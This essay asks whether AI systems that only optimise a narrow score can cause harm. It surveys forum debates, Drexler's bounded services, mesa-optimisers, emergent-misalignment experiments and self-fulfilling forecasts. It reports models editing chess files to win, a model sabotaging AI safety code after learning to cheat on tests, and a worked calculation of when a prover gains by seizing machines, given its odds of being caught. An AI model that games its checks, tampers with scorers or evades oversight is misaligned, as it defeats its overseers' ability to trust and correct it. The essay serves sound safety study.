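# Can an AI that only optimises a narrow score become dangerous through its effects on the world?

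## The question and three ways a narrow system could do harm

Many AI systems only search a large set of candidates, such as proofs, molecules, circuit layouts or pieces of code, for the one that scores highest on a fixed test. Most writing about dangerous AI concerns systems that make plans and carry them out in the world. Whether a system that only searches for high scores can also be dangerous depends on details that are easier to see in an example.

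*Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes what a programmer would have to do to make a program that helps cure cancer. Typing "cure cancer" at the prompt gets an error message, because a search algorithm by itself has no goal and nothing for a goal to refer to. So the programmer starts by building a model of human cells, some healthy and some cancerous. The model will be crude, since too much goes on in a cell for any affordable computer to simulate. The algorithm can change only which chemicals enter the modelled cells. Finally, the programmer needs a rule for scoring the result, and the post suggests a simple one, which multiplies the fraction of cancer cells that the chemical strongly disrupts by the fraction of healthy cells that it doesn't.

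Suppose one molecule disrupts 90% of the model's cancer cells and leaves 95% of its healthy cells alone. It scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A poison that disrupts every cell scores 1 × 0 = 0, and plain water, which disrupts none, scores 0 × 1 = 0. Killing cells indiscriminately therefore earns nothing, and the search can't cure cancer by killing everybody because the model contains no people. However, a patient may still swallow the highest-scoring molecule, and the score doesn't measure its effect on her liver.

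The program in this example is an *optimiser*, a system that searches a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. Its *formal criterion*, a rule that a computer can apply to any candidate to get a score, is the product of the two fractions. The *scorer* is the physical thing that applies the rule, in this case the program and the machine together. The distinction matters because only the scorer can be tampered with, by anyone with the access needed to overwrite the computer's memory. The *domain* is the set of candidates or actions that the optimiser can choose from, along with the model that it uses to judge them. Here that means chemicals and simulated cells.

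Engineers write the same structure in symbols. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes an optimiser for mobile networks that searches a permitted set Ω for the settings ω that give the best value of f(ω). The function f measures performance, such as energy use or throughput, and constraints g<sub>i</sub>(ω) ≤ b<sub>i</sub> keep quantities such as bandwidth and power within limits. Nobody knows f or the constraints as explicit formulas, and measuring them takes a lot of resources, so the optimiser uses stand-in models that are fitted to network data and take fewer resources to evaluate. A property of the network that appears in neither f nor any g<sub>i</sub> has no influence on which settings the optimiser chooses, unless it is correlated with something that does appear.

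The cancer program prints a molecule and stops, whereas an *agent* takes a sequence of actions, such as running commands, and sees their results. A system can be both an optimiser and an agent. The network optimiser comes close to being both because its settings tune a controller that runs the network, and it repeatedly receives feedback. An *oracle* is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. The cancer program is a very restricted oracle because it can answer only one kind of question. *Human review* covers everything people do to judge an output before and after they use it: reading it, simulating it, testing it physically, releasing it in stages and monitoring what happens. For a new drug, this would include laboratory work, clinical trials and monitoring patients after approval.

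### Three routes

Now suppose that somebody runs a system like this and people get hurt. It could have come about in three quite different ways.

**The system acts on the world to raise its score.** This requires that the domain include actions that reach beyond the task, that some change outside the task raise the score, and that the search or training be good enough to find that change. A system has an *incentive to affect the world* when it can change something outside the task and doing so would raise its score. The cancer program has no such incentive because it can only vary chemicals in a model, so acquiring a bigger computer, for example, isn't among its possible actions.

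A small change to the task alters this. In the comments under *Using computers to find a cure*, one reader proposed finding a proof of some theorem, possibly using resources from the external world, a goal that looks just as mathematical. Other readers reasoned that the system could take over computers everywhere to speed up its search. It might not even stop once it had a proof, because the hardware that checked the proof could be faulty, and more redundant hardware would always add a little certainty. The post's author replied that a proof isn't a state of the world that a program can steer towards. The workable target would be to get a proof checker to report "valid", and the easy way to do that is to interfere with the checker.

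The author also doubted that anyone would build such a system, because a model big enough to contain the outside world needs enormous computing power. Cutting the model down makes the search faster and removes most of the unwanted options. That is a good argument about systems that must simulate everything they affect. It is weaker for agents that can run a command and see the result, such as those OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026, which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

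On this route, the system's own search causes the harm in a fairly strong sense. The search selects the harmful act because it raises the score, and would not have selected it otherwise. People still chose the criterion and gave the system its access.

**Running the system has physical effects that nobody planned.** Computers draw current, give off heat and leak weak radio signals. For harm to follow, one of these effects has to be large, or has to reach something delicate, and the people in charge have to have missed it. If the cancer search runs for three months in a badly cooled room and starts a fire, the molecule it was looking for is irrelevant. A weather forecast with the same workload would have burned the building down too. The cause is the machine, along with whoever installed it there. (If the heat somehow raised the score, and the search could discover this, the case would belong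 with the theorem-prover.)

**People build what the system outputs, and the design harms them.** This takes a longer chain of events. The design must have a harmful property that the criterion either doesn't measure or measures on a model that gets it wrong. Human reviewers must also miss it, and people must then use the design. For example, the molecule that scored 0.855 might damage the heart or cause a different cancer fifteen years later. The score wouldn't reflect either effect, because a model of separate cells doesn't include a heart or cover that many years. An effect of using a design is an *unscored side effect* if the formal criterion doesn't measure it. In this example, the molecule's chemistry, a gap that the writers of the scoring rule left in it, and a decision to manufacture the molecule would together cause the harm.

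Answers can do this just as objects can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an oracle's answers still affect the world because people use them to make decisions. It also mentions performative prediction, in which forecasting an outcome changes how likely it is. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money, even if the program that made the forecast aimed only at a correct answer.

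With the network optimiser, software installs the output and no engineer has to approve each setting, so people have fewer chances to review it. The chain is otherwise the same.

### Only one of them needs a goal

Of the three, only acting on the world to raise a score requires anything like a goal about the world. A system has a goal in the minimal sense meant here if some process, in the search or in earlier training, picks outputs because of their effects outside the task. A server room can catch fire, or a molecule can be toxic, without any such process.

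*Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, separates the cases with an example of two programs that help a user make paperclips. One searches for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if the user followed it. The other searches for the words that would yield the most paperclips if the user read them. The second program would tend to favour persuasive words, because a plan that the user rejects produces nothing. The first would not, because it ranks plans only by their yield if followed, however unappealing they are. The user of the first program may still fail to notice something perverse in the plan, but the search did not select the plan for hiding it.

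The same holds for the cancer drug. If it is toxic to the heart, that is because the score did not include heart toxicity, and a tester who checks for it has a fair chance of finding it. A system that gained from getting past the tester would be much harder to test.

Some researchers want to prevent this kind of gain through the way a system is trained. Their proposal, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely events are and has no aims of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a predictor that can forecast how an action would change the world, but whose training objective gives it no benefit from causing the change. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls this requirement consequence-invariant training and explains it in more detail. Training may include future events as things to predict, but the predictor's real effects must not feed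 back into the choice of predictor. The rule even forbids choosing between saved versions of the model by the errors they made after release.

The last prohibition matters because a predictor is meant to keep its errors small, and it can do that either by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the second possibility as a worry about any oracle that maximises its accuracy over the long term. If developers measure accuracy only on a fixed set of past data, nothing the system does can change the answers.

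One objection is that training for low error might still produce an inner optimiser, a search process with a goal that nobody rewarded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replies that training does not reward attempts to influence future data when the dataset is already fixed. This leaves the narrower question of whether training could pass through dangerous, half-finished predictors on the way to an honest one. The absence of an incentive is therefore good evidence against a goal about the world, but not proof. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would address only harm that comes from acting for a score. The toxic molecule would still be toxic, although a good predictor could warn about it if asked.

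### Where the question came from

The question developed in online debates between about 2010 and 2014, many of them on LessWrong, about whether a powerful AI would be safe if it only answered questions or worked as a "tool". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. He argued that tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity given the available data, but a tool reports the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He saw no reason it would mislead the driver. His opponents thought reporting and acting would be much harder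 to separate in a very capable system.

At the time, the examples were route planners, chess programs and thought experiments. Today engineers use optimisers to design proteins, circuits and code, and then build them. General-purpose language models now do this kind of search too. In *AgenticControl* (2025), language models tune the settings of a controller, the part of a machine that keeps it stable and on target. One model proposes values, and another advises whether to try very different settings or refine the best ones so far. A model that can do this can often run commands too, if someone connects it to a computer. Whoever sets it up may then make it Karnofsky's tool or his agent depending on which is more convenient.

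### Accident and misuse

The question here is about accidental harm, where people want the drug to work and be safe but harm results anyway. Deliberate misuse is a different problem, such as asking the cancer program for the molecule most destructive to healthy cells, which it could probably provide. Harm caused by carelessness still counts as accidental. A company that skips a test to save money may be badly to blame, but it wasn't trying to poison anyone.

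The two problems call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making an AI system pursue its users' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because some users have terrible goals. They are writing about future general-purpose agents. The two problems are easier to separate in a narrow optimiser, because a well-meaning user and a poisoner would have to write different scoring rules.

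Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides harms other than misuse into three groups: "misalignment", where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; "mistakes", where the system causes harm without knowing it; and "structural risks", which arise between many people, organisations and AI systems. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The toxic cancer drug clearly belongs with mistakes, as its optimiser has no information about hearts. The prover that interferes with its own checker is closer to misalignment, at least on DeepMind's very broad notion of knowing.

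DeepMind leaves mistakes out of its plan because it expects them to be significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. It reasons that mistakes involve no adversary and that ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. It concedes that this is partly because "severe" is a high bar. The reasoning seems right for a power line, where the fault shows up quickly and engineers know what to look for. It is less convincing for a molecule unlike any chemists have made before, whose effects may take longer to appear than any trial lasts.

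## What it means to optimise only a formal criterion

The phrase "only optimises a score", often used to defend narrow systems, can describe three different situations. A system that is safe in one may be dangerous in another.

In the plainest case, the system searches a fixed domain. If X is the set of candidates and f is the formal criterion, it returns

x* = argmax<sub>x ∈ X</sub> f(x),

the candidate in X that gives f its largest value. (In practice it returns the best one it has found, since no computer can try every molecule.) The cancer program works this way. It needs a computer and electricity, but nothing in its comparison of two molecules refers to either.

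A different kind of system chooses actions so that a scorer in the world gives a high reading. Let A be the set of actions and r the number that the scorer will print. The system picks

a* = argmax<sub>a ∈ A</sub> E[r | a],

where E[r | a] is the average reading it expects after action a. While the scorer works properly, r equals f(x) for whatever candidate the system submits, so the formulas seem to agree. They come apart once some action can alter the scorer. Suppose that r is 1 if a proof checker prints "valid" and 0 otherwise. Looking for a proof succeeds 5% of the time, so its expected reading is 0.05. Overwriting the checker succeeds 60% of the time, so its expected reading is 0.6. A search over proofs could never make that choice, because overwriting a checker isn't a proof.

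Finally, the phrase may mean that developers trained the system on the score. Training is also a search. It looks through possible settings of a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, for settings whose outputs score well. Once training ends, the network can run without anyone computing the score again. Training optimised the score, but that does not settle whether the finished network optimises it, or optimises anything.

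### Why "kill the patient" is never a candidate

The forum post that describes the cancer program is mostly an argument that ordinary engineering produces searches over fixed domains. It was aimed at a habit, common on LessWrong, of picturing AI as a genie that grants wishes too literally and cures cancer by killing everyone. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A goal needs a domain, which is why the bare command "cure cancer" fails.
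2. Engineers choose small domains, and not only to save computing power. Goals are also easier to define on them. A paperclip is hard to define in general. It is easy to define in a crude simulation where wire comes off an endless spool and a paperclip is a piece of it bent into a certain shape.
3. The algorithm can choose only from that domain, so it never considers "kill the patient" at all. It has no need to reject the idea, and no rule has to forbid it.

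The author adds that a literal-minded genie would be harder to build than people assume. To a machine, a spoken wish is a pattern of sound that it must trace back to a speaker and her thoughts. A machine that managed this would have learned roughly what she meant. Finding a perverse reading she never considered would be a separate, very difficult problem.

This last point is probably right, but it doesn't address what worried many of the people it was meant for. Several commenters replied that they were worried about a programmer who writes down a bad formal criterion and thinks it is safe, not about a machine that misreads English. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which came up in the thread, had already described this problem. It imagines a time machine, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting the world until the result meets a criterion set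 by the user. The device takes no instructions in English. To rescue his mother from a building, the user shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. An explosion that threw her body into the street would score well on this criterion.

The post's author thought this device was dangerous because of its magical extras, such as scanners that see through walls. He proposed a simpler design, in which the machine aims only for the user to press a button, and the user presses it once his mother is safe. The button also goes off if a die lands on six many times in a row. The chance of ten sixes is 1 in 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 60 million, so the machine should rarely have to bring about anything less likely than that. He conceded that the user's risk of a stroke would go up, and suggested medical monitors. But the scorer in this design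 is a button in the world, so the machine is no longer searching over a fixed domain, and an involuntary twitch of the user's finger would meet its criterion just as well as a press made because his mother was safe.

Another commenter objected that curing cancer isn't a matter of picking the best from a list, because nobody has a good list. If the domain is too narrow, the cure lies outside it, and if it is too wide, the search never finds the cure. The author answered that generating hypotheses is itself a search, and that chemists know the laws well enough but can't afford the computation. Even so, the objection points to a steady pressure on engineers. If a domain X is part of a larger domain X′, then

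max<sub>x ∈ X′</sub> f(x) ≥ max<sub>x ∈ X</sub> f(x).

Widening a domain can therefore raise the best available score but never lower it. As computers get cheaper, people who want better drugs will add organs, whole patients and manufacturing methods to the model. This can be useful, because a criterion can penalise liver damage only if the model contains a liver. But the argument relies mostly on the domain being small, and its size depends partly on the price of computing at the time.

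### Closing the loop

In the comments, one reader asked whether people would be tempted to build an AI that has no fixed model of the world. Instead, it would learn its own model, take the action that scores highest under that model, observe the result, update the model and repeat. No engineer would have decided in advance that the system's domain contains no people.

One of the author's two replies was that closing the loop adds no ability to solve problems. The algorithms that build models and search them solve the problems, and people can use those algorithms without the loop. A self-directed AI would have no special advantage, because it would arrive in a world already full of equally clever tools.

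He also thought that nobody knew how to build the loop properly. If a system's model leaves out its own hardware, the system can't predict the effects of damage to it, but if the model includes the hardware, the system may find that interfering with itself is the easiest way to get a high score. He raised a similar difficulty with the theorem-prover that is allowed to use outside resources, because it can't work out in advance what a borrowed computer will return without doing the computation itself.

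Later developments have weakened the first reply. Programmers get further when they can run their code and read the error messages, and so do language models. Developers also use this loop in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how they now train models in mathematics and coding against automatic checkers of the final result. The second reply holds up better as a description of a hard theoretical problem, but engineers never had to solve that problem. A language model can run a command that changes its own test without an exact model of the machine it runs on.

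One small example from the same thread supports the author. A commenter suggested using a powerful optimiser to copy a person's mind by searching for a neural network that reproduces her recorded behaviour, such as her chat logs. The author predicted that the best match would be a network that had stored the recordings. The user would get some useless answers, and nobody would be hurt. This is a common result when a search over a fixed domain goes wrong, but it is less reassuring when the output is a pill.

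### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues systematically for a similar intuition in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says that even very advanced AI can take the form of services, systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop others, but none would need a goal about the state of the world.

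He addresses a worry he heard from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in about 1990, that a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess might still gain from converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later generalised this as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that preserving itself, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

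Drexler replies that the range is wide but limited to goals that extend indefinitely into the future. Acquiring a data centre over the next ten years would not help a program translate one sentence, however intelligent the program was. He borrows Bostrom's premise that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have a small, bounded goal.

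Drexler also thinks that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that would slow it down. Likewise, if developers penalise computation during training, a translation system should end up without the machinery for off-task planning. Drexler states that this requires the objective to penalise resource use and effects outside the task. Suppose that a thousand extra machines would improve a score by 0.01. With a penalty of 0.001 per machine, using them would lower the net score by 0.99. With no penalty, using them would raise it by 0.01. The penalty also has to apply to machines that the system takes without paying for them.

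Drexler also distinguishes a system's knowledge from its purpose. A good translation system needs knowledge of crime, sport and chemistry because people write about them, but it is still a function from one string of text to another. The distinction is persuasive, and it matters because people often assume that a system is safe only if it lacks knowledge.

Drexler also applies the idea to cancer. Other researchers had worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that biomedical research consists of many tasks: modelling cells, running experiments in particular laboratories, allocating money, reviewing proposals and treating patients. The law already requires human oversight of several of these. He sees no reason to give them all to one agent.

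*Thinking of tool AIs*, a forum post that responds to him, applies the idea of boundedness to YouTube's recommendation system, which ranks videos partly by how long it expects people to watch. The system doesn't resist shutdown or collect resources, yet a stronger version might keep people watching for most of the day. The post describes a hypothetical bounded version that starts suggesting random videos once a viewer has been on the site too long. Even this version could leave people in echo chambers, where they see only more of what they already watch.

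The domain in this example is narrow, since the system can only choose videos, but its criterion depends on what people do. Searching for higher scores therefore partly means searching for ways to affect people. A service can be bounded in every way that Drexler lists and still have this property. One commenter thought the extreme scenario unlikely because governments would ban YouTube first.

Drexler accepts that services can be dangerous, depending on what people do with them. His example is a system that learns by trial and error, has full access to the internet and has the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a company's share price falling and then crash a power grid. He establishes that useful AI doesn't need goals about the world. That doesn't settle whether companies will keep their systems bounded when an unbounded one is more convenient,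 and he is more optimistic about this than the last few years justify.

### One game, two domains

Chess shows that the criterion by itself determines little about what a system can do. A classical chess engine, such as IBM's Deep Blue, receives a position, generates the legal moves, looks ahead along the more promising ones and returns the move with the best value. White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, and an engine running on a computer a thousand times faster would still return one of them. Minsky's scenario can't begin there, because acquiring more machinery isn't among the moves the engine can choose.

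A language model could also play chess by typing commands into a computer. One command sends a move to the opponent's program. Others list, open or change files, one of which may hold the current position. The criterion is still 1 if the program reports a win and 0 if it doesn't. Against a very strong opponent, playing by the rules might win 2% of the time, while editing the position to remove the opponent's queen might win nearly always. In experiments, some language models have edited the position in much the same way.

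The program that reports the win only reads a file, so unless somebody makes it check how the position arose, an edited win counts as much as one earned by legal moves. The people who set the task meant winning by legal moves, so someone could object that the criterion has changed if an edited win counts. Nobody had to write such a check for the classical engine, because it could only choose from a list of legal moves.

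### What training leaves behind

The remaining sense of "it only optimises the score" concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error under a numerical reward. Drexler observes that the training algorithm uses this reward as a signal for adjusting the network, although people imagine it as something the trained agent receives and wants more of. The finished agent may run for years without any reward, and the reward isn't necessarily its goal just because it shaped the agent.

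To identify the agent's goal, if it has one, we need to separate what the agent was optimised for from what it optimises. The standard treatment of this distinction is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A designer optimised a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't optimise anything itself, and neither do most image classifiers. However, training may also produce an inner optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*, which compares possible plans by an internal objective. The programmers write the training objective, but nobody writes the internal one, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

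Their example is an agent that learns to get through mazes in which every door is red. It scores 1 if it reaches a door and 0 if it doesn't. Its internal objective could be "reach a door" or "reach something red". Either would earn 1,000 points over a thousand training mazes, so the score doesn't favour one over the other, and more training on the same mazes wouldn't change that. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent with the first objective would go to the door, while an agent with the second would go just as competently to the chair.

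Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes prefer not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy, and say the conditions under which training produces inner optimisers are very poorly understood. They also describe a worse case, in which the inner optimiser pursues the trainers' objective only as a means to its own.

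Even if training did produce a system with the score as its only goal, that system might not be safe, because it would have a strong incentive to overwrite the proof checker to get a high score.

### Experiments on narrow training

The maze is a thought experiment, but since 2025 researchers have trained language models on narrow tasks and looked at what else changed. Betley and colleagues began this work by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case code with security holes. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes talked about killing people or taking over the world, though the examples contained nothing of the kind. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

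Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original headline rate of about 20% came from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code. Both copies completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a second AI system graded the completions from 0 to 10. One unfinished sentence was about someone betrayed by a person they had trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code and about threats at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

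The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen3-235B by 1.0 and 1.2. Perhaps more usefully, the model in one DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Across the affected runs, stopping early kept an average of 93% of the skill.

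The effect of training on insecure code might be due to the examples being harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues tested milder examples. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The tasks were small and harmless, such as writing a poem. GPT-4.1 still went on to show unrelated misbehaviour, although Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

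In both of these experiments, the models imitated examples that researchers had written. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and its other bad behaviour increased at the same time. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. If the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear.

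That last result resembles a control from the original study, in which the broad misalignment largely went away when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. So the code alone can't be the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one explanation, that the examples serve as evidence during training about what sort of author would write them, and the model then writes as that author on every subject. The paper locates a small set of directions in the network's internal activity that exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%.

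Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards. They also tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Early stopping may still work, but it would do so by leaving the last part of the task unlearned.

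The effect is less solid than the early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, and at first found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the data. With lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. These experiments also don't show an inner optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because they mostly record what models write, and a model can write about world domination without searching for a way to achieve it.

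For narrow optimisers, the most important limit is that all of these models had been trained on a large part of the internet before the narrow training began. They already had some representation of villains, cheats and careless programmers, and the narrow training made it more active. An optimiser that has only handled transistor sizes and signal delays has nothing similar to activate. As Drexler argues, information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics without language.

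A circuit optimiser can still learn the wrong thing, as the maze agent does. If short wires went with fast circuits in every training example, it may learn to favour short wires, and lay out a bad chip when a fast circuit needs long ones. This error is only about wires and involves no attitude to people. When engineers give the same job to a language model, as in the controller-tuning system described earlier, the criterion may be just as narrow, but the model has information about what a test is, who wrote it and how people cheat.

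## When a narrow optimiser has an incentive to affect the world

We could tell by common sense that the cancer program has no incentive to affect the world. Common sense is less reliable when a system's choices can affect its score in several ways, so researchers have developed a more exact test.

### A path from the choice to the score

The test uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with the system's decision and score marked. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a system has this incentive for a variable if it benefits from influencing that variable, apart from its decision's other effects.

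One of their examples is a system that picks posts for a user and scores a point for each click. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more tempting than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks. Suppose that political posts make her angry and get eight clicks a day, while apolitical posts get four. The best policy is to show political posts. Now keep those posts, but imagine that she holds the calmer opinions that apolitical posts would have given her, and that she clicks only five times. Influencing her opinions is therefore worth three clicks, and the system has an incentive to do it. In symbols, there is an incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some decision d gives

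E[U(X<sub>d</sub>)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the score, X<sub>d</sub> is the value X would have taken after decision d, and U(X<sub>d</sub>) is the score with only that value swapped in.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to affect X exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the score. If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever numbers the model contains. Where a path exists, those numbers determine whether there is an incentive. For example, if an angry user clicks exactly as often as a calm one, the system gains nothing by making her angry. The absence of a path is therefore strong reassurance, provided the diagram isn't missing any arrows, but finding a path is only a reason to look more closely. The test also can't compare the strength of two incentives.

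The cancer program's choice of molecule affects the simulated cells, which in turn affect the score. If somebody manufactures the drug, the choice also affects a patient's liver, but what happens to her liver doesn't affect the score, so the program has no incentive to harm the liver or to spare it.

A theorem-prover with network access can affect its score through the outside world. Its commands can affect other people's computers, which affect how many proofs it can try, and therefore the chance that its checker prints "valid". Its commands can also affect the score more directly, by changing the checker's memory.

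A published forecast of a bank failure can influence the depositors who read it. Their reactions can affect whether the bank fails, and therefore the forecast's error. The forecaster has no tools and can output only a number, yet that number can affect its score through a large part of a country's economy.

Engineers can sometimes remove this incentive by changing the score. For a system that picks posts for a user, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the score on the clicks a separately trained model predicts, rather than the user's actual clicks, so that the system can't raise its score by changing her opinions. This works only if the model predicts what she would have clicked before earlier posts changed her opinions.

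*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns the reasons it had for its policy, from an incentive, which concerns what an optimal policy would gain. A weak system may never discover an incentive it has. However, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from its decision to its score.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a well-known example of a harmless goal pursued by harmful means. He imagines an AI whose task is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. The AI turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware for the calculation.

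According to the regress argument, which came up briefly in the debate about the cancer program, the AI wouldn't stop after finding a proof, because it could never be certain that its checker was sound. Suppose that a proof has a 90% chance of being correct, and that a checker passes every correct proof but also 1% of faulty ones. If the proof passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 0.11%. If it also passes a second, independent checker, that chance falls to about 0.0011%. The chance never reaches zero, so building another checker always seems to help a little.

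This arithmetic is valid, but it applies to only one kind of score. If the score depends on whether the theorem is really proved, another checker is useful because it may catch an error that the prover can then repair. If the score is 1 when one particular program prints "valid", the prover already has the maximum score after the first pass. Even when the score depends on a real proof, a small penalty per checker stops the prover from adding checkers indefinitely. The second checker is worth at most 0.0011 and the third at most 0.000011, so with a penalty of 0.0001 per checker the prover would add the second but not the third.

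The other premises also need checking. The prover must be able to act on other computers, which a search over proofs can't do. It must get the extra machines while its score still counts. The added computing power must help, and it may not help much if the proof needs an idea the search can't express. People must also be unlikely to stop it.

We can put numbers on this last premise. Suppose the prover has a 0.80 chance of success on the computer it was given and a 0.95 chance with machines it seizes. If people catch it, they switch it off and it scores nothing. With a chance q of being stopped, seizing machines has an expected score of 0.95(1 − q), which beats 0.80 only if

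q < 1 − 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.16.

For an easy problem, with a 0.94 chance of success on the original computer, the limit drops to about 0.01. For a very hard one, with a 0.05 chance, it rises to about 0.95, so almost any gamble is worthwhile. Unfortunately, people most want a powerful prover for the very hard problems.

The penalty for getting caught also matters. If the operators only take the extra machines away and let the prover continue, it still has its 0.80 chance, so seizing them raises its expected score for any q below 1. The choice depends on the system's own estimate of q, so a prover that wrongly concludes nobody is watching may try something that lowers its expected score.

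### Forecasts that make themselves true

A program that only makes forecasts can still affect the world, because a forecast can cause the event it predicts. Suppose a program publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run. Its developers score it by squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, so a lower score is better. If the program announces 30%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run really is 30%. If it announces 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 95%.

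Both forecasts come true at the stated rate, so neither is a lie. Their expected squared errors are

0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.21 for the 30% forecast, and

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast.

The forecast that causes the bank run has less than a quarter of the error of the one that doesn't. A program that optimises its accuracy on live outcomes would therefore choose it, even without any goal concerning banks.

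If an event forecast with probability p then happens at that rate, the forecast's expected error is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and smallest near 0% and 100%. The score therefore rewards certainty, whether or not the outcome is a disaster. If a calm forecast of 2% would also come true at its stated rate, its expected error would be about 0.02, lower than that of either other forecast.

Sometimes several answers tie for the best score, so the score doesn't determine which one the optimiser gives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects her chances. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each make themselves true, though 0.8 only precariously. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, so 0.1 and 0.9 tie, and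 the company's future depends on some detail of the program. Heitzig worries more about this freedom to choose, which a capable system could use to steer events, than about the influence itself, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced.

All this assumes that real outcomes after publication feed back into the choice of forecast, which the training rule for Scientist AI forbids.

### Answers that nobody reads

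*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a way to keep the feedback but remove the incentive to affect the world. In its *counterfactual oracle*, a separate device occasionally hides the answer from everyone (an *erasure event*), and the oracle learns only from those occasions. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't affect the outcome, for example by frightening depositors. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world. The score depends on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't influence the score through the actual world.

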